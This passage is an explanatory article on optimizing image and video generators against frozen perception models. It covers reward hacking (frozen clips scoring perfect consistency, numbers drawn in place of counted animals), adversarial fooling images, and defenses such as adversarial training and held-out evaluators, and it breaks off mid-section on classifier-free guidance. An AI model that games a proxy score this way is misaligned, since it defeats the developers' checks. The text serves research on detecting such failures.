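# Optimizing image, video and sound generators against frozen perception models

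## What happens when a perception model becomes a target

A perception model is a neural network that takes in an image, a video or a sound and returns a judgment about it, such as which object a photograph shows, which words are on a sign, how alike two pictures are, or how far each pixel moved between two frames. A generator produces images, video or sound. Developers often take a trained perception model, freeze its weights so that it no longer learns, and adjust a generator until its outputs score higher on that model. The score is then the generator's target, and it is usually called a reward when the adjustment changes the generator's own weights.

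Frozen perception models are practical targets because they already work and can score millions of outputs without new labels, whereas human ratings cost money and developers need new ones whenever the generator changes. Most perception models are also differentiable, so developers can use calculus to find how to change each pixel to raise the score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) gave a small demonstration with OWL-ViT, a network that locates whatever object a text query names. They penalized an image generator for every person OWL-ViT found in its pictures of a farmers' market. Most of the pictures had people in the background before the training, but only vegetables remained afterwards.

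The claim that a perception model "already works" applies only to particular inputs, though. Benchmarks measure its accuracy on photographs and recordings that people made without regard to any network's score, whereas optimization produces inputs because of their score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) likened high test accuracy to a "Potemkin village", a facade that holds up on natural data but fails on inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally. A generator can arrive at such inputs without anyone intending an attack, because training raises the score and some of the highest-scoring inputs may be very unlike anything a camera has recorded.

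By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once somebody starts optimizing for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues express this in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) as a gap between two functions, $\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, where $r^{\star}$ is the value the developer would place on output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\tilde r$ is the score that stands in for it. Choosing outputs by $\tilde r$ favors whatever raises $\tilde r$, including measurement error. Early in training, score and quality tend to rise together. Later the generator reaches outputs unlike anything in the scoring network's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. The score then rises while quality stays flat or falls, which is called reward hacking.

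### Four routes from a score to a generator

Let $s(x)$ be the frozen model's score for an output $x$. The most direct route is gradient ascent on the pixels themselves. Start from any image, or from noise, and repeat

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x s(x_k)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. This takes full access to the perception model's gradient and needs no generator at all. Nothing in the formula refers to what real images look like, which is why early experiments of this kind yielded "fooling images", meaningless to people and confidently labeled by classifiers.

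Guidance adds a generator as a restraint. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise $x_T$ and running a denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ many times. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current image $x_t$, given the prompt $c$, and the sampler removes some of it to get the slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$. Guidance shifts that estimate using the gradient of the score:

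$$\hat\epsilon_t = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - w\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t} s(x_t)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $w$ sets the strength of the push. The generator's weights don't change, so every step still moves the image toward something plausible. But $x_t$ is noisy, and the perception model was trained on clean images. Clark and colleagues explain that a developer can either train the perception model on noisy images, which rules out using an off-the-shelf network as is, or apply it to the denoiser's one-step estimate of the clean image, which is blurry when the noise is high. Latent optimization, a related method, uses the gradient to adjust the starting noise and also leaves the weights unchanged.

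Reward-gradient fine-tuning changes the weights. Clark and colleagues maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

the average reward $r$ of finished images over prompts and starting noises. To do so they differentiate through the perception model and back through the sampling steps into a small set of added weights. Going back through all fifty steps made the gradients explode, and differentiating through the last step alone gave the best return on computing time. The perception model receives only finished images, which removes the trouble with noise. But the denoiser, which under guidance held images close to natural ones, is now the thing that training alters.

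Score-only methods do without the perception model's gradient. That makes them usable with scores that have none, such as a count of correctly spelled words. In the common form of score-only reinforcement learning, the generator makes a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraftOOD*, give the standard version, whose update direction is

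$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \sum_k \log p_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_{k+1}\mid x^{(i)}_k, c\big), \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{Std}(R)+\varepsilon}$$

where $R_i$ is the score of output $i$, $\bar R$ is the group's mean, and the inner sum runs over the sampling steps that led to that output. Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost on statistical distance from the reference model, meaning the generator as it was before optimization. Best-of-N selection is simpler still. It draws $N$ outputs from the reference model and keeps $\arg\max_{i\le N} s(x_i)$, with no training whatever.

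Where a gradient exists, ignoring it makes training much slower. Clark and colleagues' method, which uses the gradient, learned more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning algorithm when optimizing a score for aesthetic quality.

### Adversarial solutions, degenerate solutions and narrow gains

An adversarial solution scores high through patterns that the perception model responds to but that people don't see or wouldn't accept as evidence. Clark and colleagues deliberately produced some by prompting a generator for a mouse and rewarding it when ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labeled the picture "cat". The animals kept the shape of a mouse but gained cat-like fur. A person still sees a mouse, but the fur was enough for ResNet-50 to label the picture "cat" because the classifier relies heavily on texture.

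A degenerate solution is an output that achieves a good score trivially, even though the perception model measures it correctly. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two common measures of consistency between video frames. One uses RAFT, a network that estimates optical flow (how far and in which direction each pixel moves between frames), to shift one frame along the estimated flow and measure its mismatch with the next. The other compares neighboring frames using features from DINO, an image-recognition network. Li and colleagues suppressed the motion in edited clips by holding every second frame, then every fourth, then freezing the whole clip on its first frame. The RAFT error fell from 33.20 to 23.39, 16.08 and finally 0.03, while DINO consistency rose from 0.869 to a perfect 1.000. Both measurements were correct,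 since a frozen clip is perfectly consistent, but human raters preferred the original in 96% of votes even against the mildest suppression.

These two failures need different fixes. A perception model that resists misleading textures might prevent the mouse with cat's fur. A more accurate RAFT would leave the frozen clip's error at 0.03, because the problem is the choice of target. Milder forms of this problem occur in ordinary training runs. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) describes a reward for local consistency that lowered a motion score from 92 to 85 through "a trivial solution of slowing down motion". *NoisEasier* (2026) reports that rewards for agreement between picture and text also often push video toward static content.

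In many runs, the generator gets better at the property the network measures and worse at others. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards separately. With an object detector as the reward, it matched prompts better and produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle, but its aesthetic scores declined. With a network that predicts human preferences as the reward, it produced vivid, oversaturated pictures and got the objects right less often. Training on both rewards together reduced this tradeoff but didn't eliminate it.

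Hong and colleagues count all of this as reward hacking. Whether that label fits depends on what $r^{\star}$ contained. It seems right if the developer wanted good pictures in general, and less obviously right if the developer needed only the correct objects in the frame. But every reward the researchers tried also produced damage that no developer would want, including duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merging into a bear's head.

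### Whether less access means less hacking

Hong and colleagues relay a conjecture from earlier work that methods using the reward's gradient are more prone to hacking because they have direct access to it. Li and colleagues' comparison seems to support this only in part. With a target that combined appearance and frame-to-frame consistency, latent optimization removed 55% of the motion, and reward-gradient fine-tuning removed 61% on clips that had real motion to begin with (28% over all clips). Best-of-N selection among ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss. But when they fine-tuned a different video generator, CogVideoX-2b, on the same target, motion rose by 19%, so the outcome depends on the generator as well as the reward.

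Another advantage of best-of-N, unrelated to gradients, is that it can only return what the reference model already makes, and the candidates in that test did not resemble the deliberately frozen clips. Score-only reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit because it changes what the generator makes. Fu and colleagues ran three score-only algorithms on the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B. The reward was the average score across frames from HPSv3, a network that predicts human preferences between still images. They tracked motion separately with a benchmark measure, Dynamic Degree.

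| Training, as reported by Fu and colleagues | HPSv3 (the reward) | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 4.70 | 48.61 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 |

The better an algorithm did on the reward, the less its videos moved, even though none of the three used HPSv3's gradient. Adversarial solutions also appear without gradients. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a generator on prompts for a given number of animals, with a vision-language model supplying the score. The generator came to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. These results suggest that such failures depend on how far the generator is optimized against a given score, and that gradients make that optimization faster.

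### Why gradients find adversarial solutions

They do it by adding up very small effects. Goodfellow and colleagues make the argument with the simplest possible score, a weighted sum of pixel values, $s(x) = w^{\top}x$. Suppose no value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The best use of that allowance is to move every value by exactly $\epsilon$, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The score then rises by

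$$w^{\top}\big(\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big) = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the mean absolute weight. The cap on each pixel stays the same as images get larger, while the gain grows in proportion to $n$.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and the mean absolute weight is 0.01, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, this change raises the classifier's confidence from 5% to 95%. No viewer could tell the two pictures apart.

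Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If all the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each value moves up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.015. The aligned change is stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, here 388. Testing a network on noisy photographs therefore reveals little about this weakness, because random noise will practically never match the harmful direction, while the gradient of the score points straight along it.

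The calculation is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate to 99%. These images have only 784 pixels, so each pixel has to move much further than in a larger image. The pattern of changes had no recognizable connection with the shapes of the two digits. For a deep network, they replaced $w$ with the gradient at the current image. A single step of 0.007 per value then changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, gave to a photograph.

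Researchers disagree about whether linearity explains the weakness of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along the line from an image to its adversarial version. On the linear account, both images should lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. They did not, and the adversarial direction crossed more bends in the function than a random direction did. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) offers some support for the linear account but also notes that linear classifiers do not always have the problem. One of the rival explanations it reviews is that adversarial changes carry "non-robust features", patterns that help to tell categories apart in the data but that people don't use. A classifier trained only on adversarial examples can learn something from them.

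The arithmetic holds despite this dispute, because it requires only many inputs and a direction in which their small effects add up. But it describes an unusually strict limit of 1/255 per pixel, which nobody imposes on a generator. A generator is limited by the range of images its weights can produce, so its adversarial solutions will often be easy to see, like the cat's fur on the mouse.

### How people detect reward hacking

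The basic method is to track the score and an independent judgment during training and find where they diverge. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, did this for FLUX.1, an image generator, with a text-reading network's accuracy as the reward. They showed 21 people 20 groups of four images, one from the untrained generator and three from trained versions. Two of the trained versions came from the same run of a standard score-only method, one from an early stage, where the reading score was 0.87, and one from a later stage, where it was 0.95. The early version won 17.86% of the votes for overall quality and the late one 8.09%. On text accuracy, the property in the reward, 82.62% of the votes were for a tie. The last 0.08 of reading score brought almost no improvement that people could see, and the lettering had grown until it crowded out the rest of the picture.

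Votes are too slow to collect at every step, so Wang and colleagues also built an automatic version. They multiplied the reading score by a quality term from UnifiedReward, a general-purpose image evaluator, and added a constant. This corrected score rose from 0.449 before training to 0.548 at the early stage, then fell to 0.481 at the late stage while the raw score kept climbing, so a developer could stop training near the peak. Wang and colleagues caution that UnifiedReward tracks the trend of the hacking but cannot measure its degree precisely.

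UnifiedReward serves there as a held-out evaluator, a judge that played no part in the optimization. Such a judge helps only if it misses different flaws than the reward does. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, VisionReward, a learned evaluator held out of training, missed the same flaw as the reward, and its scores rose as the videos stopped moving. A learned score for motion quality also rose, from −0.34 to 0.47 in the run that ended with almost no motion. Hong and colleagues tested eight existing scorers on 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible structural faults, and counted how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, with ties worth half. The results ranged from 39% to 68%, where chance would give 50%. General vision-language models also miss some flaws. The one that Li and colleagues used as a judge gave the original clips 5.29 out of 7 and fully frozen clips only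 3.71, but it gave 5.38 to clips with every second frame held.

Human ratings are therefore hard to replace, especially for finding failures nobody has described yet. Once someone has described a failure, a narrow automatic check can detect it instead. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) sorts these checks by the input they need. A check for unrequested garbled lettering needs only a single image. Gradual drift is hard to judge from one image, so the check compares the new output with the frozen reference model's output for the same prompt.

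Checking images one at a time cannot reveal a loss of variety. Clark and colleagues saw their generators improve at first and then collapse into making nearly the same high-scoring picture every time, though each copy may be good on its own. Detecting this takes a diversity measure, such as the average difference between outputs generated from the same prompt but different starting noise. Clark and colleagues interpreted the collapse as a sign of deficient rewards. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes this with a proof that maximizing expected reward leads to collapse however good the reward is, because the average is highest when all the probability sits on the top-scoring output. By this argument, a better perception model would change which picture the generator repeats, and only a term outside the reward, such as a penalty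 for moving away from the reference model, would stop the repetition.

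## Image classifiers and fooling images

Without a generator, only the range of values a pixel can take constrains the optimization. Researchers have studied this case mostly with image classifiers, networks that give an image a probability for each category they were trained to recognize. The optimization searches for an image that maximizes one category's probability. These studies often use ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, and MNIST, which has 60,000 small grayscale scans of handwritten digits.

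In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) attacked AlexNet, whose first guess was correct for 57.4% of ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, which classified 99% of digits correctly. They had hoped for pictures that people would recognize, but got static, stripes and abstract patterns that the classifiers labeled with near certainty. They called these "fooling images".

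### Static, patterns and gradients

Two of their three methods were evolutionary and used only the classifier's scores. The program stored the best image so far for each category. It repeatedly picked a stored image, changed it at random and ran the classifier on the result. If the new image scored higher in any category than the image stored for it, the new image replaced the stored one.

The direct encoding stores an image as a list of pixel values, which start as random noise and change independently. The pattern encoding stores a small function that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so one change to the function alters the whole picture and tends to produce symmetry and repetition. It can also produce recognizable images. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to breed pictures by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet often gave those pictures labels related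 to those the breeders had given them.

On digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and none of the images looked like digits. On ImageNet, patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Static reached only 21.59% after 20,000, although it passed 99% in 45 categories. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labels correctly is 86.7%, so a high score doesn't distinguish a photograph from a fooling image.

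Someone who knows a fooling image's label can often see where it came from. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the search only has to produce the features that set a category apart from the other 999, and can leave out the rest of the object. Many images also repeated one element many times. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the confidence usually dropped a little, so each copy had been adding evidence.

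The third method was plain gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. It also reached 99.99% confidence, and most of the resulting images were unrecognizable.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, but not $p(x)$, how likely the image is to occur. Training sets borders between categories across the whole space of possible images, most of which look nothing like photographs. An image in the "starfish" region and far from its borders is confidently labeled a starfish, however strange it looks.

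Newer classifiers can also be fooled. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran both evolutionary attacks on AlexNet and on two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Static had looked weak in 2014 because the search was short. Increasing the trials per category from about 8,000, the original setting, to 50,000 raised AlexNet's median confidence on static from 26% to 99.9%. ViT-B/16, the most recent of the three, was the easiest to fool with static and reached 95% even in the short search.

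A much cruder method, SPOOF, starts from a black image, gives one random pixel a random value in one color channel, and keeps the change if the target category's probability rises. After 50,000 trials, the median confidence was 96.9% on AlexNet, 98.0% on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16. Fewer than 4% of the pixels had changed, so the images were almost entirely black.

Classifiers share some of these weaknesses. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns against one AlexNet and gave them to a second one with different random starting weights, both networks gave the same label to 64% of the images, but both had at least 99% confidence for only 6%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreement fell to about 20%. A search can fool several networks more easily when it targets them all directly. When the search optimized the average confidence of three different networks,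 that average passed 90% in 231 of the 1,000 categories after 4,000 generations.

### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious defense is to train the classifier on fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added such images to the training set as an extra category, trained a new network, and evolved new images to fool it.

Fifteen rounds of this didn't work on digits. The median confidence of new fooling images dipped to 72.5% in the fourth network but was back at 99.15% in the fifteenth, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that the pattern images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. When they gave the new ImageNet network 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures, it classified 45 of them as fooling images. So it had learned the general look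 of the pattern encoding, and retraining blocks that way of drawing even for pictures that people would accept.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the defense on all three of their networks and tested it against three kinds of attack. Each cell gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

| Network, as reported by Gupta and colleagues | Patterns | Static | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
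| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

The defense clearly worked in one case out of nine, static against ResNet-50. The comparison is weaker evidence against the defense than it looks, because SPOOF had three times as many trials against the retrained networks, and the retraining changed only each network's last layer, not the features beneath it. The 2014 experiment trained a whole new network, which may be why confidence in the patterns fell so much more there. Neither study ran repeated rounds of full retraining on ImageNet, so the outcome of doing that is unknown.

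### Restricting the search to plausible images

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and changes what the search may propose. An image prior is a preference for images with the statistics of photographs. The simplest one penalizes differences between neighboring pixels:

$$\max_x\; s(x) - \lambda \sum_{i,j}\Big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the category's score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly roughness is penalized. Other hand-made priors blur the image slightly after every step, shift it at random, or pull pixel values toward the average. They help but lower the score somewhat. In the 2014 experiments, pulling values toward the average lowered the mean confidence only to 98.6%. Heavier blurring made some pictures clearer, but many categories never reached 99%. Later researchers got recognizable pictures from CLIP, a network that matches images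 with text, by optimizing at several image scales at once.

Smoothness is a weak description of a photograph, and a trained generator is a better one. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers, the code $z$, into an image, and searched over codes:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z\; \Phi_h(G(z)) - \lambda\lVert z\rVert$$

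$\Phi_h$ is the classifier's output for category $h$, and neither network's weights change. The generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the internal features of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. The researchers kept every number in the code within the range that real photographs produce. The pictures looked almost real, with coherent objects and natural colors.

But a generator that can only draw plausible pictures might be the only source of their plausibility. To test this, the researchers trained three new classifiers, each with 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered categories, they cut the photographs into quarters and reshuffled them for the first network, recolored them for the second, and blurred them for the third. With the same generator, the search then produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and blurred detail for those categories. Much of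 the structure therefore came from the classifier, and AlexNet-like networks evidently encode more information about whole objects than the fooling images had suggested.

Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its category and how recognizable it was, and they chose their settings by looking at the pictures. Image quality dropped when the classifier's design differed from CaffeNet's. Some dog categories produced blobs of fur instead of whole dogs. They traced this to the training data, where only 4% of the Irish terrier photographs showed the dog in a standard pose. When they moved those photographs into a separate category and retrained the classifier, the generated images showed whole terriers.

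The same method exposed a weakness in a video classifier, which made almost no use of frame order. The method produced clips with abrupt jumps between frames, and the researchers found that shuffling the frames of a real video barely changed the classifier's decision.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Image priors restrain the search and leave the classifier's weaknesses in place. Adversarial training goes after the weaknesses. Ordinary training picks weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on labeled images. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss that any small change $\delta$ could cause:

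$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization plays the attacker and the outer minimization plays the defender. For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer. Take two categories, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the logistic loss, and a limit of $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel value:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w^\top(x+\delta)+b)}\big)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w^\top x+b)\,+\,\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|}\big)$$

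The extra term, $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, is the amount by which imperceptible changes could shift the classifier's output in Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation, and training now subtracts it from the margin. If the two categories are equally common, a pixel's weight adds more to the average margin than it subtracts only when the pixel's mean value differs between the categories by more than $2\epsilon$. The classifier therefore no longer benefits from using faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels.

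Deep networks have no such formula for the inner maximum, so *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) approximates it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and pulls the change back inside the limit if it has gone outside. The paper found that training against these multi-step attacks made networks resistant to them, which earlier work on ImageNet had not found.

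### Pictures from a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 this way and then ran ordinary gradient ascent on it. They began each picture from a blurry random image with roughly the colors and layout typical of its category, and took 60 steps toward the category's label. They used no generator or smoothness penalty. The results were recognizable animals, objects and scenes.

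During training, the attacker could change an image by at most 3 in Euclidean distance, or about 2 brightness levels out of 255 per value if the change is spread evenly. The image-generating search could go as far as 40, or about 26 levels. The training objective doesn't cover changes that large. The gradient still pointed toward real features at that distance, but this is an empirical finding that the min-max formula doesn't guarantee.

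The robust classifier's pictures beat those of BigGAN, the leading generator at the time, on one standard measure of image quality but not on another. The Inception Score is higher when another ImageNet classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. The robust classifier scored 259.0, BigGAN 233.1 and real photographs 331.9. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN scored 7.4 and the robust classifier 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to carry over from one classifier to another and so inflate a score based on a classifier's confidence.

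A robust classifier could also learn the wrong features. One robust network, trained only to tell horses from zebras, seems to have associated horses with blue sky, and optimizing a zebra picture toward "horse" failed to produce a plausible horse. The sky was a large, visible and reliable difference between the two sets of photographs, and adversarial training doesn't stop a classifier from using such differences.

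The robust ResNet-50 classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against roughly 76% for an ordinary one. This loss of accuracy has since shrunk. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust ImageNet classifiers with 50% to 84% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 26% to 64% under attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. It still finds a substantial drop in accuracy between ordinary and robust networks of the same design.

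Joint energy-based models follow the older idea that a classifier should also learn $p(x)$. They can generate images as well as label them, but they are far less robust to adversarial changes than adversarially trained networks. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines the two training objectives and reports strong robustness, near-original accuracy and competitive generation on small-image datasets and subsets of ImageNet. Other researchers have used robust classifiers in diffusion sampling.

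### Matching a network's internal activity

Model metamers help test whether fooling images arise because a category label describes so little of an image. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, took a natural image or speech clip, recorded a network's activations at one layer, and adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations, a much richer target than a label. People could recognize the metamers from early layers but not those from the deepest ones.

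Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran the test on many more networks. With $A$ the activations for the natural image and $A'$ those for the metamer, they minimized

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

over 24,000 gradient steps, and kept a metamer only if its activations matched far better than those of random image pairs and the network gave it the original's label. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. They got about 89% of natural images right. For metamers from the last stages of standard networks, they did about as well as guessing, which gives 6%. Many of those metamers looked like noise, and late-stage speech metamers sounded like it.

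Networks trained without labels had the same problem, and so did networks trained to rely more on shape by using images with altered textures. The texture bias behind the mouse with cat's fur therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in every vision network tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness penalty to the metamers of an ordinary network also helped, but less. Late-stage metamers from robust networks were still harder to recognize than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant).

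A network can be adversarially robust without responding to images as people do, because adversarial training teaches it to ignore small changes that people ignore. The min-max objective doesn't penalize it for also ignoring large changes that people notice, which is the mismatch a metamer exploits. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from a study of more recent robust classifiers, including large ones such as ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

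Most of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the others and found that the other networks' accuracy closely tracked people's. They suggest using other networks to screen out unrecognizable metamers before running experiments with people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) applies this idea during optimization by matching several networks at once. In one configuration, networks outside the ensemble recognized 42% of late-stage metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. However, results varied widely between networks, and the same configuration did rather poorly on early-stage metamers, at 48%.

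## Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Nguyen and colleagues got nearly natural pictures out of a classifier by searching only among images that a trained generator could produce. Classifier guidance applies the same idea to diffusion models. The diffusion model estimates how plausible an image is, a classifier estimates how well it fits a label $y$, and Bayes' rule combines the two. For an image $x_t$ that still contains noise,

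$$p(x_t\mid y) = \frac{p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)}{p(y)}$$

Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image removes $p(y)$, which is the same for every image:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model already supplies $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, because its noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ approximates that gradient times $-\sigma_t$. A classifier $p_\phi$ supplies the other term. Multiplying through by $-\sigma_t$ and scaling the classifier term by the strength $w$, here called the guidance scale, gives the earlier formula for guidance, with $\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$ as the score $s(x_t)$. Bayes' rule corresponds to $w=1$. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) also gives a version for samplers that add fresh randomness at every step. In this version, the denoiser outputs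 a Gaussian distribution for the next image, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and guidance moves the mean to $\mu + w\Sigma g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the classifier's log-probability at $\mu$. This treats the log-probability as linear over one step, which is reasonable if the steps are small and the classifier's output doesn't jump after tiny changes to the image.

A larger guidance scale $w$ amplifies differences in the classifier's probabilities. Since $w\nabla\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$ is the gradient of $\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)^w$, the sampler is meant to produce images in proportion to $p(x_t)\,p_\phi(y\mid x_t)^w$. Suppose two images are equally plausible, and the classifier gives the first a 90% chance of showing a corgi and the second 50%. The first is 1.8 times as likely to be sampled at $w=1$ and about 357 times as likely at $w=10$.

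A classifier trained only on clean images quickly loses accuracy as the noise in $x_t$ increases. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on clean photographs of faces to recognize those labeled female, then added noise as a diffusion model does. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noising steps. To handle the noise, Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on ImageNet images at all the noise levels the generator passes through. The classifier's weights stay fixed during sampling, but a new set of labels or a new noise schedule requires a new classifier.

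### Fidelity and diversity as the scale rises

Dhariwal and Nichol first guided a generator trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier assigned the intended category a probability of about 50%, but the images didn't look like that category. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, and the pictures of Pembroke Welsh corgis looked like corgis. They also guided a conditional generator, which receives the label as an input.

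The table shows their results at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, measures fidelity. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, measures diversity. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, depends on both fidelity and diversity.

| Generator | Scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
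|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

With the conditional generator, a larger guidance scale raises precision and Inception Score but lowers recall, and FID is best at an intermediate scale. Even a perfect classifier would reduce diversity, because raising $p(y\mid x)$ to a high power concentrates sampling on the images where that probability is highest.

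For the generator without labels, weak guidance made FID worse than no guidance at all. The classifier gave the intended classes a probability of about 50%, but people did not find the images convincing. This is the closest these experiments came to an adversarial solution, and stronger guidance from the same classifier removed it. Stronger optimization therefore does not always make the problem worse, at least while the denoiser keeps correcting the image.

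### Whether guidance attacks the metrics

The Inception Score and FID both rely on an ImageNet classifier, and classifier guidance follows the gradient of another one. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) note that guided sampling resembles a gradient-based attack, and they ask whether it improves these metrics simply because it is "adversarial against such classifiers". Using different networks for guidance and evaluation only partly guards against this, since adversarial examples tend to transfer between classifiers.

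Their test was to remove the classifier. They trained one conditional diffusion model and hid the label in a fraction of the training examples, with 10% and 20% working about equally well. The same network could then estimate the noise with or without a label $c$, and sampling exaggerated the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon_t = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

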